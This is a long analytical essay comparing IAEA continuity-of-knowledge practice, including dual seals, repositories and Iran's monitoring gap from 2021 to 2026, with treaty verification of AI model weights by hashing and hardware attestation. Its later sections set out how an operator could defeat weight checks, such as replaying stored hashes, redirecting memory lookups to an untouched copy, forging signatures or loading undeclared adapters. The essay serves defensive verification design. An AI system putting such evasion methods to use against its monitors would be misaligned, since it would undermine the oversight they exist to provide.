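When nuclear material is difficult to remeasure, the IAEA normally applies two safeguards measures instead of one, so that it can trust the record more and repeat fewer measurements. Spent fuel in dry storage is a typical case. In the year to June 2025, the agency approved a dual system for a dry store in Brazil.

Under the 2001 glossary's strict definition, two devices must cover each plausible way of diverting the material, work independently, and not be vulnerable to the same failure or method of tampering. Two different types of seal can qualify, as can a seal and a camera. A second camera of the same type is useful as a backup if the first breaks down, but it may have the same weaknesses.

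Suppose each of two cameras has a 1 in 100 chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that both cameras fail is 1 in 10,000. If half of the failures come from a shared power supply, the chance is about 1 in 200. A shared weakness matters even more in a deliberate attack, because an operator who knows about it will exploit it. Switching off the lights disables any number of ordinary cameras, but a fibre-optic seal still works in the dark. Someone who has learned to counterfeit the seal still has to replace the one on the cask in view of the camera.

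A seal and a camera can easily lose their independence when they are connected. An electronic seal can trigger a camera, which is useful when the operator's own staff attach and remove seals. But if the camera takes pictures only when the seal reports an opening, anyone who stops the seal from reporting also stops the camera. Also taking some pictures at fixed or random times would avoid this.

The requirement to cover every plausible path is hard to meet in an AI data centre. A seal on a server's case and a camera facing the server do not make a dual system, because neither covers the network cable.

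A dual system gives an acceptable result only when both devices worked as specified, the data from both agree with the operator's declarations, and there is no sign of tampering. Bean and colleagues object to this rule because, as they read it, inspectors lose continuity of knowledge whenever either device fails. They would rather lower the confidence and rely on the remaining device if it is good enough. If each device fails once in a hundred years of use, the strict rule gives an unacceptable result about twice as often as a single device would, which conflicts with the aim of measuring less.

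But an operator who plans to defeat two devices has to start with one of them, and that failure may look like an accident. If inspectors ignore it, he has only one device left to defeat. A sensible compromise would be for inspectors to rely on the working device for a limited time while someone repairs the other.

### Anomalies and re-verification

Under the IAEA's current glossary, only verifying the material finally settles whether any is missing after an anomaly in containment or surveillance, the same rule that applies to broken seals. An anomaly removes support for the conclusion that nothing is missing, but it does not show that the conclusion is false. For example, if a camera's footage goes dark for forty minutes, the most likely explanation is a power cut, and the fuel is probably still where it was.

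The 2001 glossary distinguishes two kinds of unsatisfactory result. A broken seal or an interruption in the lighting can make a result "not acceptable", and inspectors must then take the follow-up actions specified for that facility. A result may be "inconclusive" if the cause is a normal activity that the operator declared in advance, such as parking a vehicle in front of a camera. If a measure has been compromised, or may have to be, the IAEA normally expects to be told by the fastest means available.

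If a seal appears to be broken, inspectors can first check other records, such as camera images. Bean and colleagues ask what to conclude if a camera in the same area shows no undeclared activity, but they leave the question open. The answer should depend on whether the camera had a clear view and took pictures often enough to catch someone opening the container. If so, the seal may be faulty. If doubts remain, the inspectors have to measure the container's contents.

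Measuring the material again re-establishes what is there and starts a new record, but it does not reveal what happened during the gap. This hardly matters for plutonium, because an operator who took 8 kg out of a vault and put all of it back has no material left for a bomb. With model weights, however, the operator could have trained another model during the gap and then restored the approved weights, so the missing record matters a great deal.

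### Spent fuel that nobody can measure again

Inspectors cannot remeasure material in a closed underground repository, though everything so far assumes that they can if they must. On 22 October 2026 the Finnish government licensed an underground repository at Olkiluoto, on the country's west coast. It was the first repository for spent fuel to receive an operating licence, according to World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026). The operator, Posiva, will seal the fuel in iron and copper canisters and place them permanently in tunnels 400 to 450 metres down in the bedrock, according to Xinhua's *Finnish regulator backs operating license for world's 1st spent nuclear fuel repository* (2026). Disposal cannot begin until Posiva finishes commissioning the plant and the regulator approves the tests, according to EconoTimes' *Finland Grants First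 Operating License for Permanent Spent-Fuel Site* (2026).

Finch, Chernikova and colleagues, in *Containment & Surveillance and Canister ID Applied to the Final Disposal*, write that repositories for spent fuel lead to an "unprecedented reliance" on continuity of knowledge. Inspectors will measure each fuel assembly for the last time before it goes into a canister. Any error in that measurement, or doubt about what happened between the measurement and the burial, becomes permanent.

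The last chance to see the assemblies is at the encapsulation plant, where the operator loads them into canisters and closes the lids. Most of the equipment there can be standard, but cameras inside the shielded cell must withstand radiation, and the cell needs spares in case some fail.

Welding a canister is practically irreversible, so it helps to find gaps in the record beforehand. The IAEA and the European Commission are developing software to do this, called the Near Real Time System, and had a first prototype for the Finnish site by mid-2025. The software checks that the instruments have delivered their data and that the operator's declarations have arrived and are consistent, then compares the two. If they match, the operator receives a notice that the next step, such as the weld, may go ahead. In ordinary safeguards, an inspector might discover a gap months later and order a new measurement,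 but this system has to find it before the weld and within the plant's working schedule.

The canisters then travel to the repository in transport casks. Finch and colleagues expect that the casks may need two independent seals, and that the operator's staff will almost certainly have to attach and remove them, possibly every day. A neutron detector could travel with each cask. If the canisters are taken out of their casks and held above ground, dual measures would cover the holding area.

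Someone could try to bring fuel back up while the repository is open. That may be for decades, since Posiva applied for a licence that runs to the end of 2070. Detectors in the access tunnels would monitor for radiation moving towards the surface, but old fuel radiates weakly, and an operator could hide a canister in a heavy shield or under a load of excavated rock. Finch and colleagues therefore recommend several independent measures at every access point. For instance, weighing vehicles as they enter and leave could reveal a load that is many tonnes too heavy.

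Inspectors may also want to confirm that a canister arriving underground is the one that left the encapsulation plant. An engraved number could cause corrosion and weaken a canister that must last for a very long time. Weight, heat and radiation are poor ways to tell canisters apart, because the operator will try to load most of them in much the same way. Researchers have instead cut patterns into the inside of the lid, which an ultrasonic probe can read from outside in about five minutes. A tungsten plate under the lid could also identify the canister, using holes that let gamma rays through in a coded pattern, though the signal fades as the fuel ages. When Finch and colleagues wrote in 2018, both methods had only been demonstrated in the laboratory.

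Once a repository's operator has filled and closed the tunnels, nobody can inspect the seals on anything below. The rock then serves as the containment, but unlike a wall, it has no sharp boundary to monitor. The IAEA's solution is a "restricted zone" around the repository where nobody may dig. The state declares the zone's limits, and inspectors monitor it for violations with tools such as satellite images and seismic sensors that detect undeclared digging. Researchers are also using simulations to assess whether muons, rock-penetrating particles from cosmic rays, could help safeguard a repository.

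If the monitoring stopped for a week, inspectors would have to rule out theft by arguing from how long one takes, because they could not measure the fuel as they would elsewhere. Nobody can reach a canister through 400 metres of rock in a week, and the digging would leave a shaft and a heap of rubble that inspectors could find afterwards. Theft would be much harder to rule out after a gap of several years.

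## Losing continuity of knowledge: Iran from 2021 to 2026

The IAEA has lost continuity of knowledge in Iran twice in recent years. By June 2022 it could no longer say how many centrifuges Iran had made, and since June 2025 it has not known where Iran's enriched uranium is. The agency has concluded that it can never restore the centrifuge record, but inspectors could compare a new measurement of the uranium with the agency's last estimate, dated 13 June 2025.

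### Reduced access from February 2021

A centrifuge is a fast-spinning cylinder that separates uranium-235, the kind a bomb needs, from the slightly heavier uranium-238. In 2015 Iran agreed with six powers, including the United States and China, to limit its uranium enrichment. The deal, called the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, let the IAEA monitor more than Iran's ordinary safeguards agreement did. Inspectors could monitor the workshops that made rotors, the spinning tubes of centrifuges, and bellows, the flexible joints between sections of a rotor. They could also monitor heavy water, which some reactors need, and uranium ore concentrate, the powder from which enrichment ultimately starts.

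The United States left the deal in May 2018. A year later Iran began to drop its commitments, and on 23 February 2021 it stopped implementing them altogether, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). It also stopped applying the additional protocol that day. Inspectors could still visit the enrichment plants because the ordinary safeguards agreement remained in force, but they lost access to the centrifuge workshops and the heavy water plant.

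The IAEA's monitoring equipment stayed in place for another sixteen months, so the agency could still hope to fill the gap later with the recorded data. But it needed Iran's permission to reach the equipment, and a camera that nobody can service may stop recording months before anyone finds out. In September 2021 Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, told its 35-state Board of Governors that Iran was not responding to requests for access. According to Crisis Group, a research organisation that studies conflicts, he added that the agency's confidence in maintaining continuity of knowledge had "recently significantly further declined".

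In June 2022 Iran removed all the equipment installed for the deal. The IAEA then lost continuity of knowledge about the production and stocks of centrifuges, rotors, bellows, heavy water and ore concentrate.

Inspectors still knew a good deal about the centrifuges in use. Before the attacks of June 2025, Iran's three known enrichment plants held 125 full-sized cascades, or linked groups of centrifuges, with more than 20,000 centrifuges in total. But inspectors could not tell how many others Iran had built and kept elsewhere.

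### The attacks of June 2025 and the last estimate

On 12 June 2025 the Board found that Iran was not complying with its safeguards agreement, because it had failed since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material and activities at several locations. The same day, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June but cancelled when Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that morning.

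The United States joined the attacks on 22 June, and they ended two days later. The IAEA had stopped inspections when the bombing began, and by the end of June it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, wrote to Grossi on the first day of the bombing that Iran would take "special measures to protect our nuclear equipment and materials". Grossi replied that Iran must declare any material it moved out of a safeguarded facility. The agency has not learned what the special measures were or where the uranium is now.

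Its estimate for the day the attacks began is as follows:

| Enriched uranium | Estimate for 13 June 2025 (kg) | Change since the previous quarterly report (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| As gas for centrifuges, up to 2% uranium-235 | 2,391.1 | +169.7 |
| As gas, up to 5% | 6,024.4 | +515.6 |
| As gas, up to 20% | 184.1 | −90.4 |
| As gas, up to 60% | 440.9 | +32.3 |
| In other chemical forms | 834.4 | none |
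| Total | 9,874.9 | +627.3 |

The most worrying material is the 440.9 kg enriched to up to 60 per cent uranium-235, which is less than a twentieth of the total. Weapons-grade uranium is about 90 per cent uranium-235, and most of the enrichment work needed to reach that level is already done at 60 per cent. Grossi has warned that Iran could make as many as ten bombs from this stock if it chose to.

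The agency based its estimate on Iran's declarations, inspections up to 12 June and how the plants had been running. It had itself verified 432.9 kg of the 440.9 kg, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (June 2026). Only about 8 kg was estimated, so inspectors would have a reliable figure to compare with a new measurement of this material.

### A partial return, and a second war

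Inspectors returned to the undamaged Bushehr nuclear power plant at the end of August 2025. In September, Grossi and Araghchi signed an agreement in Cairo on procedures for inspecting all the declared sites, including the bombed ones. Over the next two months, inspectors carried out ten inspections and design checks at Bushehr and in Tehran. On 20 November, the Board asked Grossi to report on the location, quantity and enrichment of Iran's uranium, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated the same day.

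By late February 2026, inspectors had made at least one visit to every undamaged facility that held nuclear material but had not visited any of the bombed ones, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026). The agency had to monitor the bombed sites through commercial satellite images. These showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched up to 20 and 60 per cent, and activity at the bombed enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow. The agency could not confirm the purpose of any of this activity from the images.

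On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and the IAEA again stopped its inspections. Satellite images later showed damage to the entrance buildings of an enrichment plant at Natanz and severe damage to the heavy water plant. Inspectors returned to Bushehr at the start of June. That month the agency reported that it could not provide any information on the current size, composition or location of Iran's enriched uranium stockpile.

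On 9 September the Board reported Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in twenty years. Twenty-three states voted in favour, China, Russia and Niger voted against, and eight abstained. The stated reason was Iran's failure to cooperate with the old investigation of uranium traces at undeclared sites, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). The missing stockpile was not the formal basis for the vote, but the resolution also called for steps to show that Iran had not diverted nuclear material. In a statement published as the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), France, Germany, Britain and the United States, which proposed the resolution, called it a procedural step that had been due since the finding of June 2025. Russia and China can veto any action by the Security Council.

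The IAEA sent its latest report to member states on 13 November 2026. Inspectors had visited only Bushehr in the previous quarter, from 12 to 15 September. The agency still did not know the exact location of the new Isfahan plant or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

By then the agency had gone seventeen months without checking the highly enriched uranium, though it aims to be able to detect the diversion of one bomb's worth within one month.

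### Why Iran refuses, and how the IAEA answers

Iran's main reason is the threat of further attack. In February 2026 it wrote to the IAEA that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". In November it told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the US president was publicly threatening its nuclear facilities, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). It also objected to an American offer of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and asked that inspectors' findings remain confidential.

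Iran has also complained that the IAEA failed to condemn the attacks, and cited this when it suspended cooperation in 2025, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). Its ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, has argued that safe access to the bombed sites is materially impossible, and that blaming Iran for the break in monitoring confuses the victim with the aggressor. President Masoud Pezeshkian said in September 2026 that Iran would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

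The IAEA holds that the safeguards agreement remains in force and that Iran cannot suspend it or make cooperation depend on an end to the threats. Grossi has repeatedly said that nobody should attack nuclear facilities, and the agency accepts that the attacks created an unprecedented situation. It has offered to take Iran's security concerns into account and, in November, encouraged Iran to consider gradual steps. According to the four Western states, Grossi has said that no technical obstacle now prevents inspectors from reaching the bombed facilities.

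Iran's security concern is reasonable, because an accurate declaration would reveal where the uranium is, and an attacker could use a leaked declaration to target it. But this concern does not explain every refusal. The IAEA offered to examine the design information for the new Isfahan plant at an office in Tehran, well away from the site, and by September it had still not seen the information.

None of this shows that Iran has diverted uranium. The agency's finding is that it cannot verify that there has been no diversion.

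### What inspectors could learn about the uranium

If Iran relented, it would first send the IAEA a special report on its enriched uranium and updated design information for the damaged plants. The two sides would agree on how to reach the material safely. Inspectors could then weigh the containers, measure the enrichment and compare the results with the estimate for June 2025.

If inspectors found all 440.9 kg of the uranium enriched to 60 per cent, they would know that Iran had not made a bomb from that stock, whatever had happened to it in the meantime. If they found only 400 kg, weighing it would not show whether the missing 40.9 kg was under a collapsed tunnel, had leaked from a broken container or was at a hidden plant.

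If Iran has enriched uranium since June 2025, measuring the other stocks in the table could reveal some of that production, because enrichment uses up one stock to make another. Producing 10 kg of 60 per cent uranium from 5 per cent uranium, with leftovers at 2 per cent, would consume about 193 kg of the 5 per cent stock and leave about 183 kg at 2 per cent. Inspectors who measured everything would find too little 5 per cent uranium and too much at 2 per cent, but they could miss small amounts. A one per cent error in measuring the 5 per cent stock is 60 kg, enough to make about 3 kg of 60 per cent uranium, and bomb damage could make the error larger.

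A plant that started from natural uranium would not affect the figures in this table. It would need roughly 1.5 tonnes to make the same 10 kg, if the leftover uranium contained 0.3 per cent uranium-235. The IAEA cannot say whether that much is missing, because it has had no independent record of Iran's ore concentrate since 2021. It also cannot rule out that Iran has enough unrecorded centrifuges to enrich it.

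Inspectors could account for all 9,874.9 kilograms and still be unable to rule out secret production during the gap. They would have to look for any secret plant using satellite images, environmental samples and visits to undeclared places, which are harder to arrange without the additional protocol.

### Why the centrifuge record is beyond repair

Inspectors have no recent total of Iran's centrifuges to compare with a new count. If Iran shows them 5,000 machines in storage, they will count 5,000 whether Iran made only those or made 8,000 and hid the rest.

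Inspectors could ask for workshop logs and purchase records, and check whether the steel and carbon fibre Iran bought match the number of rotors it says it made. This might expose a careless lie, but the records would be Iran's own, and Iran could leave out a workshop and still keep them consistent. The bombing has made verification harder because it hit buildings in Tehran, Karaj and Isfahan where Iran made centrifuge parts, and may have destroyed some of the machines that inspectors had counted in the enrichment plants.

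The heavy water plant was running until the attacks of June 2025, more than four years after the IAEA last verified it. Inspectors could measure the heavy water in the tanks today, but not how much the plant made in those years or how much Iran moved elsewhere. The same is true of uranium ore concentrate.

A new count would still be useful, because inspectors could start a new record from it. According to Israel National News, Grossi told reporters in late November 2025 that his aim was to "restore continuity of knowledge". That could mean linking a new measurement of the uranium to the old estimate, but for the centrifuges it can only mean keeping better track of them from now on.

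### Knowing a state and knowing a history

A new measurement shows the present state of something, but recovering its history requires a record made at the time or traces of what happened. Uranium leaves fairly good traces because its atoms do not disappear and enrichment moves them between stocks in predictable proportions. But if Iran had driven all 440.9 kg to a secret site in July 2025 and brought it back a year later, the uranium would weigh the same as if it had never moved. This would matter less for uranium than for model weights, because none of the uranium would be missing.

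History matters to nuclear inspectors when they cannot be sure they have seen everything. If they knew how many centrifuges Iran had made since 2021, they could subtract the ones they had found and the ones Iran had destroyed to work out how many were left to find. Without the production record, they can describe the current state of only the machines Iran shows them.

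## Hash checks and hardware attestation: what a matching hash proves

A verifier who hashes the weights on a server learns what is there now, much like an inspector who finally gets to weigh Iran's uranium, but without any measurement error. An inspector can bring her own scales, though, whereas the operator's computer usually produces the hash. Most of the work in designing a check goes into making that computer's output trustworthy.

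### One check, step by step

The example server holds a 400 GB model spread over eight accelerators. In this example, the two sides have agreed to divide the weights into 400,000 blocks of 1 MB. A check has six steps, and at each one the verifier relies on someone or something.

| Step | What happens | What the verifier relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | Before monitoring begins, a program hashes the approved weights and the verifier keeps the result | Whoever supplied the weights and ran the program |
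| Challenge | The verifier sends an unpredictable number and names the blocks to check | Its own random number generator |
| Reading | Software on the server reads those blocks from accelerator memory | The software reading the memory that the model really uses |
| Computing | The software hashes the blocks together with the challenge | The processor running the software as written |
| Signing | The device signs the answer with its private key | The manufacturer, and nobody having extracted the key |
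| Comparing | The verifier checks the signature and compares the answer with the expected one | Its own computer and records |

An error in the original hash persists, as does an error in the first measurement of a fuel assembly. If the operator supplies the hash of a different model, that model will pass every later check. To prevent this, the verifier has to see the approved weights, or both sides have to watch a machine they trust compute the hash.

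The verifier could store the 400,000 block hashes as a list, which would take up 12.8 MB. A Merkle tree reduces this to 32 bytes. The program joins the block hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 200,000 hashes, and repeats this until a single hash, called the root, remains after 19 rounds. A change to any bit of any block changes the root. To show that a block belongs to the tree, the operator needs to supply only the block and 19 neighbouring hashes, one from each round, which total 608 bytes. The verifier uses these to recompute the root and checks that it matches the stored one.

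The tree also saves time because its blocks are independent, so an accelerator can hash thousands of them at once, whereas ordinary SHA-256 works through a file from beginning to end. In *Sentry*, Gan and Ghodsi (2025) used this to hash models directly in GPU memory. An ordinary processor needed up to 26 seconds to hash one of their test models, the 8.6 GB GPT2-XL. With SHA-256, an A100 data-centre GPU was about 52 times faster. At that rate, each accelerator in the example server would need at most about three seconds to hash its 50 GB share, and all eight could work at the same time. Gan and Ghodsi also got identical hashes from four types of GPU, so a verifier can compute the expected answer on different hardware.

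### Why the challenge has to be fresh

If the verifier asked only for the root, the correct answer would always be the same 32 bytes. The operator could save them, delete the model and keep sending them for years. Asking for the hashes of particular blocks hardly helps, because the operator could save the 12.8 MB list of all the block hashes instead.

The verifier therefore picks a new random number each time, and the server has to hash it together with the weights:

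answer for a block = SHA-256(challenge, then block)

The operator can't reuse an old answer, because each challenge is different. The challenge also has to be hashed before the weights. As SHA-256 works through a block of weights, it carries forward only 32 bytes of intermediate results. If the challenge came last, the operator could process every block in advance, keep 32 bytes for each and delete the weights. When the challenge comes first, the operator has to process the whole block again for each new challenge.

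The verifier also needs to know the right answer to each challenge. This is easy if it has its own copy of the weights, but operators will want to keep most frontier models secret. The verifier could instead prepare a stock of challenges and answers at the start, on a machine that both sides supervise, and use each pair once. The operator must not see the pairs beforehand. A thousand of them take up only 64 KB. Alternatively, the server could send the blocks themselves with their paths through the tree, but this gradually reveals the model. At 300 blocks a week, the verifier would have seen up to 3.9 per cent of the example model after a year.

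Some schemes use the challenge in a weaker way. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), a protected program hashes the weights once, at startup, and reuses that hash for every later answer. The device signs the stored hash together with the verifier's random number. This proves that the signature is new, but the hash may be weeks old.

Even a freshly computed answer does not show where the blocks came from. The server might have fetched them from a disk after the challenge arrived, though a strict deadline could make that harder.

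### Finding the weights in memory

Software normally scatters a model's layers across an accelerator's memory. Gan and Ghodsi tried copying them into one continuous stretch before hashing, but this takes as much extra memory as the model itself. A faster version leaves the layers in place and uses a lookup table to find them. For GPT2-XL, it needed only 54 MB of extra memory.

Under a treaty, an operator who controls the lookup table could point it at an untouched copy of the approved weights while running a different model. Every block the verifier hashed would match. The example server has room for both models, with 328 GB left for temporary data.

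Gan and Ghodsi built their system to protect companies that download models from the internet, so they did not try to prevent this. They assumed that an attacker tampers with the model before it reaches GPU memory and that whoever runs the check is honest. Their speed figures still apply under a treaty, but the assumption of honesty fails because the party running the check is the one under suspicion.

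### How many blocks to check

A verifier who checks only some of the blocks can work out the chance of catching a change. If a share p of all blocks has changed and the verifier picks n at random, the chance of finding at least one is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose the operator has changed 1 per cent of the 400,000 blocks, or 4,000. If the verifier checks 300 random blocks, the chance of finding at least one changed block is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 per cent, and the verifier reads 300 MB instead of 400 GB. If the operator has changed only one block, the chance is 300 in 400,000, or 0.075 per cent. Checking a new random sample of 300 blocks every day for a year would raise it only to about 24 per cent, even if the change stayed in place the whole time.

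Ordinary training slightly changes nearly all the weights, and loading a different model replaces them, so checking a few blocks would reveal either. A deliberate edit can be much smaller. An operator could alter all one million weights in a single block of the example model without changing any other block.

A full hash covers every block, so it detects a change to a single block as reliably as it detects a different model. Since a full hash should take only seconds on the accelerators, sampling is worthwhile mainly when the verifier has to move the blocks over a slow connection, or checks so often that full hashes would interfere with the server's work. *AttestLLM* (2025), a scheme for language models on users' own devices, uses sampling. It checks a few layers each time the model has produced a set number of tokens (word fragments), but it looks for a hidden watermark in the layers instead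 of hashing them.

The verifier has to choose the blocks as unpredictably as it chooses the challenge, because an operator who knew the 300 blocks in advance could leave those unchanged and alter the others.

### What secure hardware measures

The operator could still rewrite the software that reads and hashes the memory. Attestation is meant to solve this problem. The processor sets up a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, which is meant to keep the machine's owner from reading or altering what is inside. The processor then signs a report on the software that started there. The verifier checks the signature and compares the report with the software both sides approved.

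Accelerators can produce attestation reports, but the ones researchers have described do not cover the model's weights. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) examines the reports of Nvidia's H100. Nvidia burns a unique secret into each chip during manufacture. When the chip starts, it combines this secret with measurements of its firmware to produce the key that signs its reports. A chain of five certificates links that key to Nvidia. The report contains 64 records, each with a hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. The verifier compares these hashes with reference values from Nvidia.

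A valid report therefore shows that the verifier is dealing with a genuine H100 running approved firmware in the right mode, but not which model is in its memory.

The arrangement is similar on Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of accelerators. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the verifier combines a report from the server's Intel processor with one from the GPU, and the measurement covers the software loaded at launch. *C8s* (2026) describes a system for running many such servers. In that system, the processor's report covers everything from the firmware to the deployed application, and the GPU's report confirms that the GPU is in its protected mode.

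The weights can still be part of this chain if the approved application hashes them. The processor's report identifies the application, and the application reports the hash. *Trusted Model Environment* works this way. Its guarantee holds only if the application reads the memory the model uses and contains no function that changes the weights or loads others.

Another weakness is that checking a model when it loads does not guarantee its integrity during inference. *SILK* (2026) points out that an attacker may be able to modify the weights in memory before the accelerator uses them, and proposes hardware that checks the data as it streams in from memory. For a small model with half a billion weights, this check added 0.41 per cent to the time needed to read all the weights.

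In *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025), Spoczynski and Melara present a framework from Intel's research laboratories that hashes the weights on the same GPU that runs the model. They try to shorten the time between checking the weights and using them. The framework could already do the hashing, but they wrote that hardware attestation of the result would have to wait for TDX Connect, an Intel technology that extends the processor's protected area to accelerators.

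It is uncertain how far a rival state could rely on any of this. Nvidia designed its protections to stop an attacker who controls the server's software and can tamper with the connections between its chips. Gu and colleagues note that the protections do not cover sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip's packaging to probe the memory inside. Such an attack is difficult and may well destroy the chip, but a state with thousands of chips could ruin a few while practising. Nvidia also keeps much of the design secret, so the researchers had to piece it together from patents, open-source drivers and intercepted messages.

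### Matching the tested model to the deployed one

A match can be useful even if the verifier knows nothing about what the weights do. Suppose two states agree to test each other's models for dangerous abilities. One could submit a harmless model and deploy another. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose running models in trusted execution environments and showing that the code and weights are the same in evaluation as in deployment or training. The environment would run only code that both sides had approved, and neither side would see the other's secrets.

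If inspectors test a model in March and a server reports that model's hash in June, the March results apply to the weights on that server. A matching hash from the end of a declared training run would likewise show that the tested model came from that run, not a longer, undeclared one.

Scher and Thiergart expected minimal versions of these techniques to be available soon, but warned that existing chips might not withstand attacks by well-resourced states. Their prediction has held up reasonably well, since researchers have now described protected programs that hash the weights and sign the result. Their warning still applies, because Nvidia's design isn't meant to stop physical attacks.

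Scher and Thiergart also discuss adding a secure processor next to each accelerator, in an enclosure that destroys the chip if it detects tampering. This processor could compare the accelerator's memory with the declared workload, so the verifier would depend less on the accelerator's own security. They thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. They were less optimistic about verification in general, and wrote that most of the mechanisms they studied needed years of research before anyone could use them.

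### What a match leaves open

Scher and Thiergart have good reason to include the code along with the weights, because the same weights can behave quite differently depending on the code around them.

An adapter is the clearest example of what a matching hash can miss, because it leaves the base model's hash unchanged. Spoczynski and Melara write that adapters need their own measurement, cryptographically tied to the base model's. *Trusted Model Environment* hashes the two together. The combined hash covers an adapter that the operator declares when the program starts, but not one that he loads afterwards. The verifier can rule that out only by examining the software.

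The operator can also change the system prompt (the standing instructions a language model receives before each user's question) or the code that controls which tools the model may use and which answers a safety filter blocks. *Trusted Model Environment* addresses part of this problem with a signed statement that links each output to the model, the prompt and the user's input. A verifier who wanted the same assurance under a treaty would need to approve the prompts and code as well as the weights, and approve them again after each change, and companies make such changes often.

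Finally, a match on one server provides no information about other copies. If inspectors find 8 kg of plutonium in a vault, they know this plutonium is not also in a secret workshop. Weights can be copied, so the approved weights can be in both places, and the operator can train the second copy while the first passes every check.

### Harmless mismatches

A mismatch is also hard to interpret. An inspector who finds 7.99 kg of plutonium instead of 8 kg can ask whether measurement error explains the difference. But one wrong bit in a 400 GB model changes the root hash as much as if the operator had loaded another model.

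The verifier can use the Merkle tree to find the altered block by comparing the two hashes just below the root, going down into the half that differs, and repeating this for 19 steps. If only one block out of 400,000 is wrong, the likely cause is a memory error, since data-centre accelerators correct most of these automatically, but not all. The verifier could have the block compared bit by bit with the original to see whether the change looks like an accident, such as one flipped bit among 8 million, or involves thousands of altered weights.

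If the hashes of nearly all blocks don't match, the operator may have retrained the model or may only have spread it over a different number of accelerators. The two sides can avoid mismatches caused by spreading the model differently if they choose blocks small enough to stay whole in any permitted arrangement and number them by their place in the model instead of in memory.

Changing the number format is harder to handle because it changes the weights themselves. Operators often quantize models, storing the weights in fewer bits, to make them cheaper to run. The verifier could keep a reference hash for each approved format. If both sides agree on the conversion program and it always gives the same result, a trusted machine can repeat the conversion and confirm that nothing else changed.

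Spoczynski and Melara write that every such change requires a new measurement and signature, and that a typical company may have to verify dozens of versions of its models a day. A treaty could limit how often operators change approved models, at some commercial cost, or provide for automated approvals. The verifier would still need a routine for the remaining mismatches. A data centre with 12,500 servers would produce about 34 mismatches a day if each server had one a year. The verifier could treat them as the IAEA treats broken seals, as a reason to investigate and re-verify.

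### Signatures after December 2026

The verifier depends on a digital signature to know which device answered. Some of the mathematics behind these signatures came into doubt on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased AI models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards, which are newer algorithms designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to these standards by the first half of 2027.

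American agencies had referred to the discoveries three days earlier. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The National Security Agency (NSA) nevertheless told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to the new standards. NIST (2026), the American institute that published those standards, reaffirmed its confidence in them.

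Outside experts have tried to infer from the NSA's guidance which algorithms are affected. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, noticed that the guidance tells operators to look for several kinds of elliptic curve, which many modern signatures use, but does not list RSA, an older method. He concluded that 256-bit curves such as P-256 are probably broken or much weaker than experts had believed. He thinks RSA and the larger curve P-384 might be adequate for now, but he wants everyone to move to ML-DSA, a post-quantum signature scheme.

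The security researcher Steven Bellovin reads the guidance similarly in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), and adds that the risk is unknown. In *What do we do with keys?*, Garrett (2026) considers the more innocent explanation that the NSA does not want to encourage anything weaker than necessary. But he thinks the decision by the browser makers Google and Mozilla to move away from P-256 points to a real problem.

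If these experts are right, comparing hashes is still safe. The list that Valsorda quotes covers signatures, certificates and key exchange, but not SHA-256. Nothing suggests that anyone can build a second set of weights to match a given hash.

However, an operator who could work out a device's private key from its public key could sign any report, including one containing the verifier's latest challenge, on a computer that had never held the model. Valsorda suggests that the attack may be so expensive that only a few organisations could carry it out. A state that wanted to cheat on a treaty could be one of them, so the official reassurance means little here. The signed logs of cameras and electronic seals would have the same weakness if they used the affected algorithms.

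The signatures may be hard to replace where the keys are in hardware. Many computers hold their identity key in a small security chip called a TPM. According to Garrett, most TPMs more than a couple of years old support only P-256 and RSA with short keys. He estimates that extracting a key from a TPM costs a few tens of thousands of dollars at most. A state that owns the computer could easily afford this, so even before December a TPM's signature was weak evidence when the operator was a state.

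An accelerator's key may be harder to extract, but the secret behind it is burned into the chip. New firmware might be able to produce a different kind of signing key, but the old identity key would probably have to certify it. That certification would be of little use if a forger could copy the old key.

A treaty that starts from scratch could require ML-DSA in all new monitoring devices, perhaps alongside a conventional signature in case someone finds a flaw in ML-DSA. The verifier should also keep its own dated copies of every report it receives, because an operator who later breaks a key could forge old reports in his own files but not in the verifier's. If the server has to hash the challenge together with the weights, an operator who can forge signatures still needs access to the approved weights to compute the right answer, although he could do so on any machine.

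### A measurement, not a seal

Even if all of this works, matching hashes on 1 March and 1 November verify the weights only for the few seconds each check takes, whereas an intact seal would cover the eight months in between. Hourly checks would force an operator who replaced the weights to restore the originals much more often, but they would still leave the time between checks uncovered.

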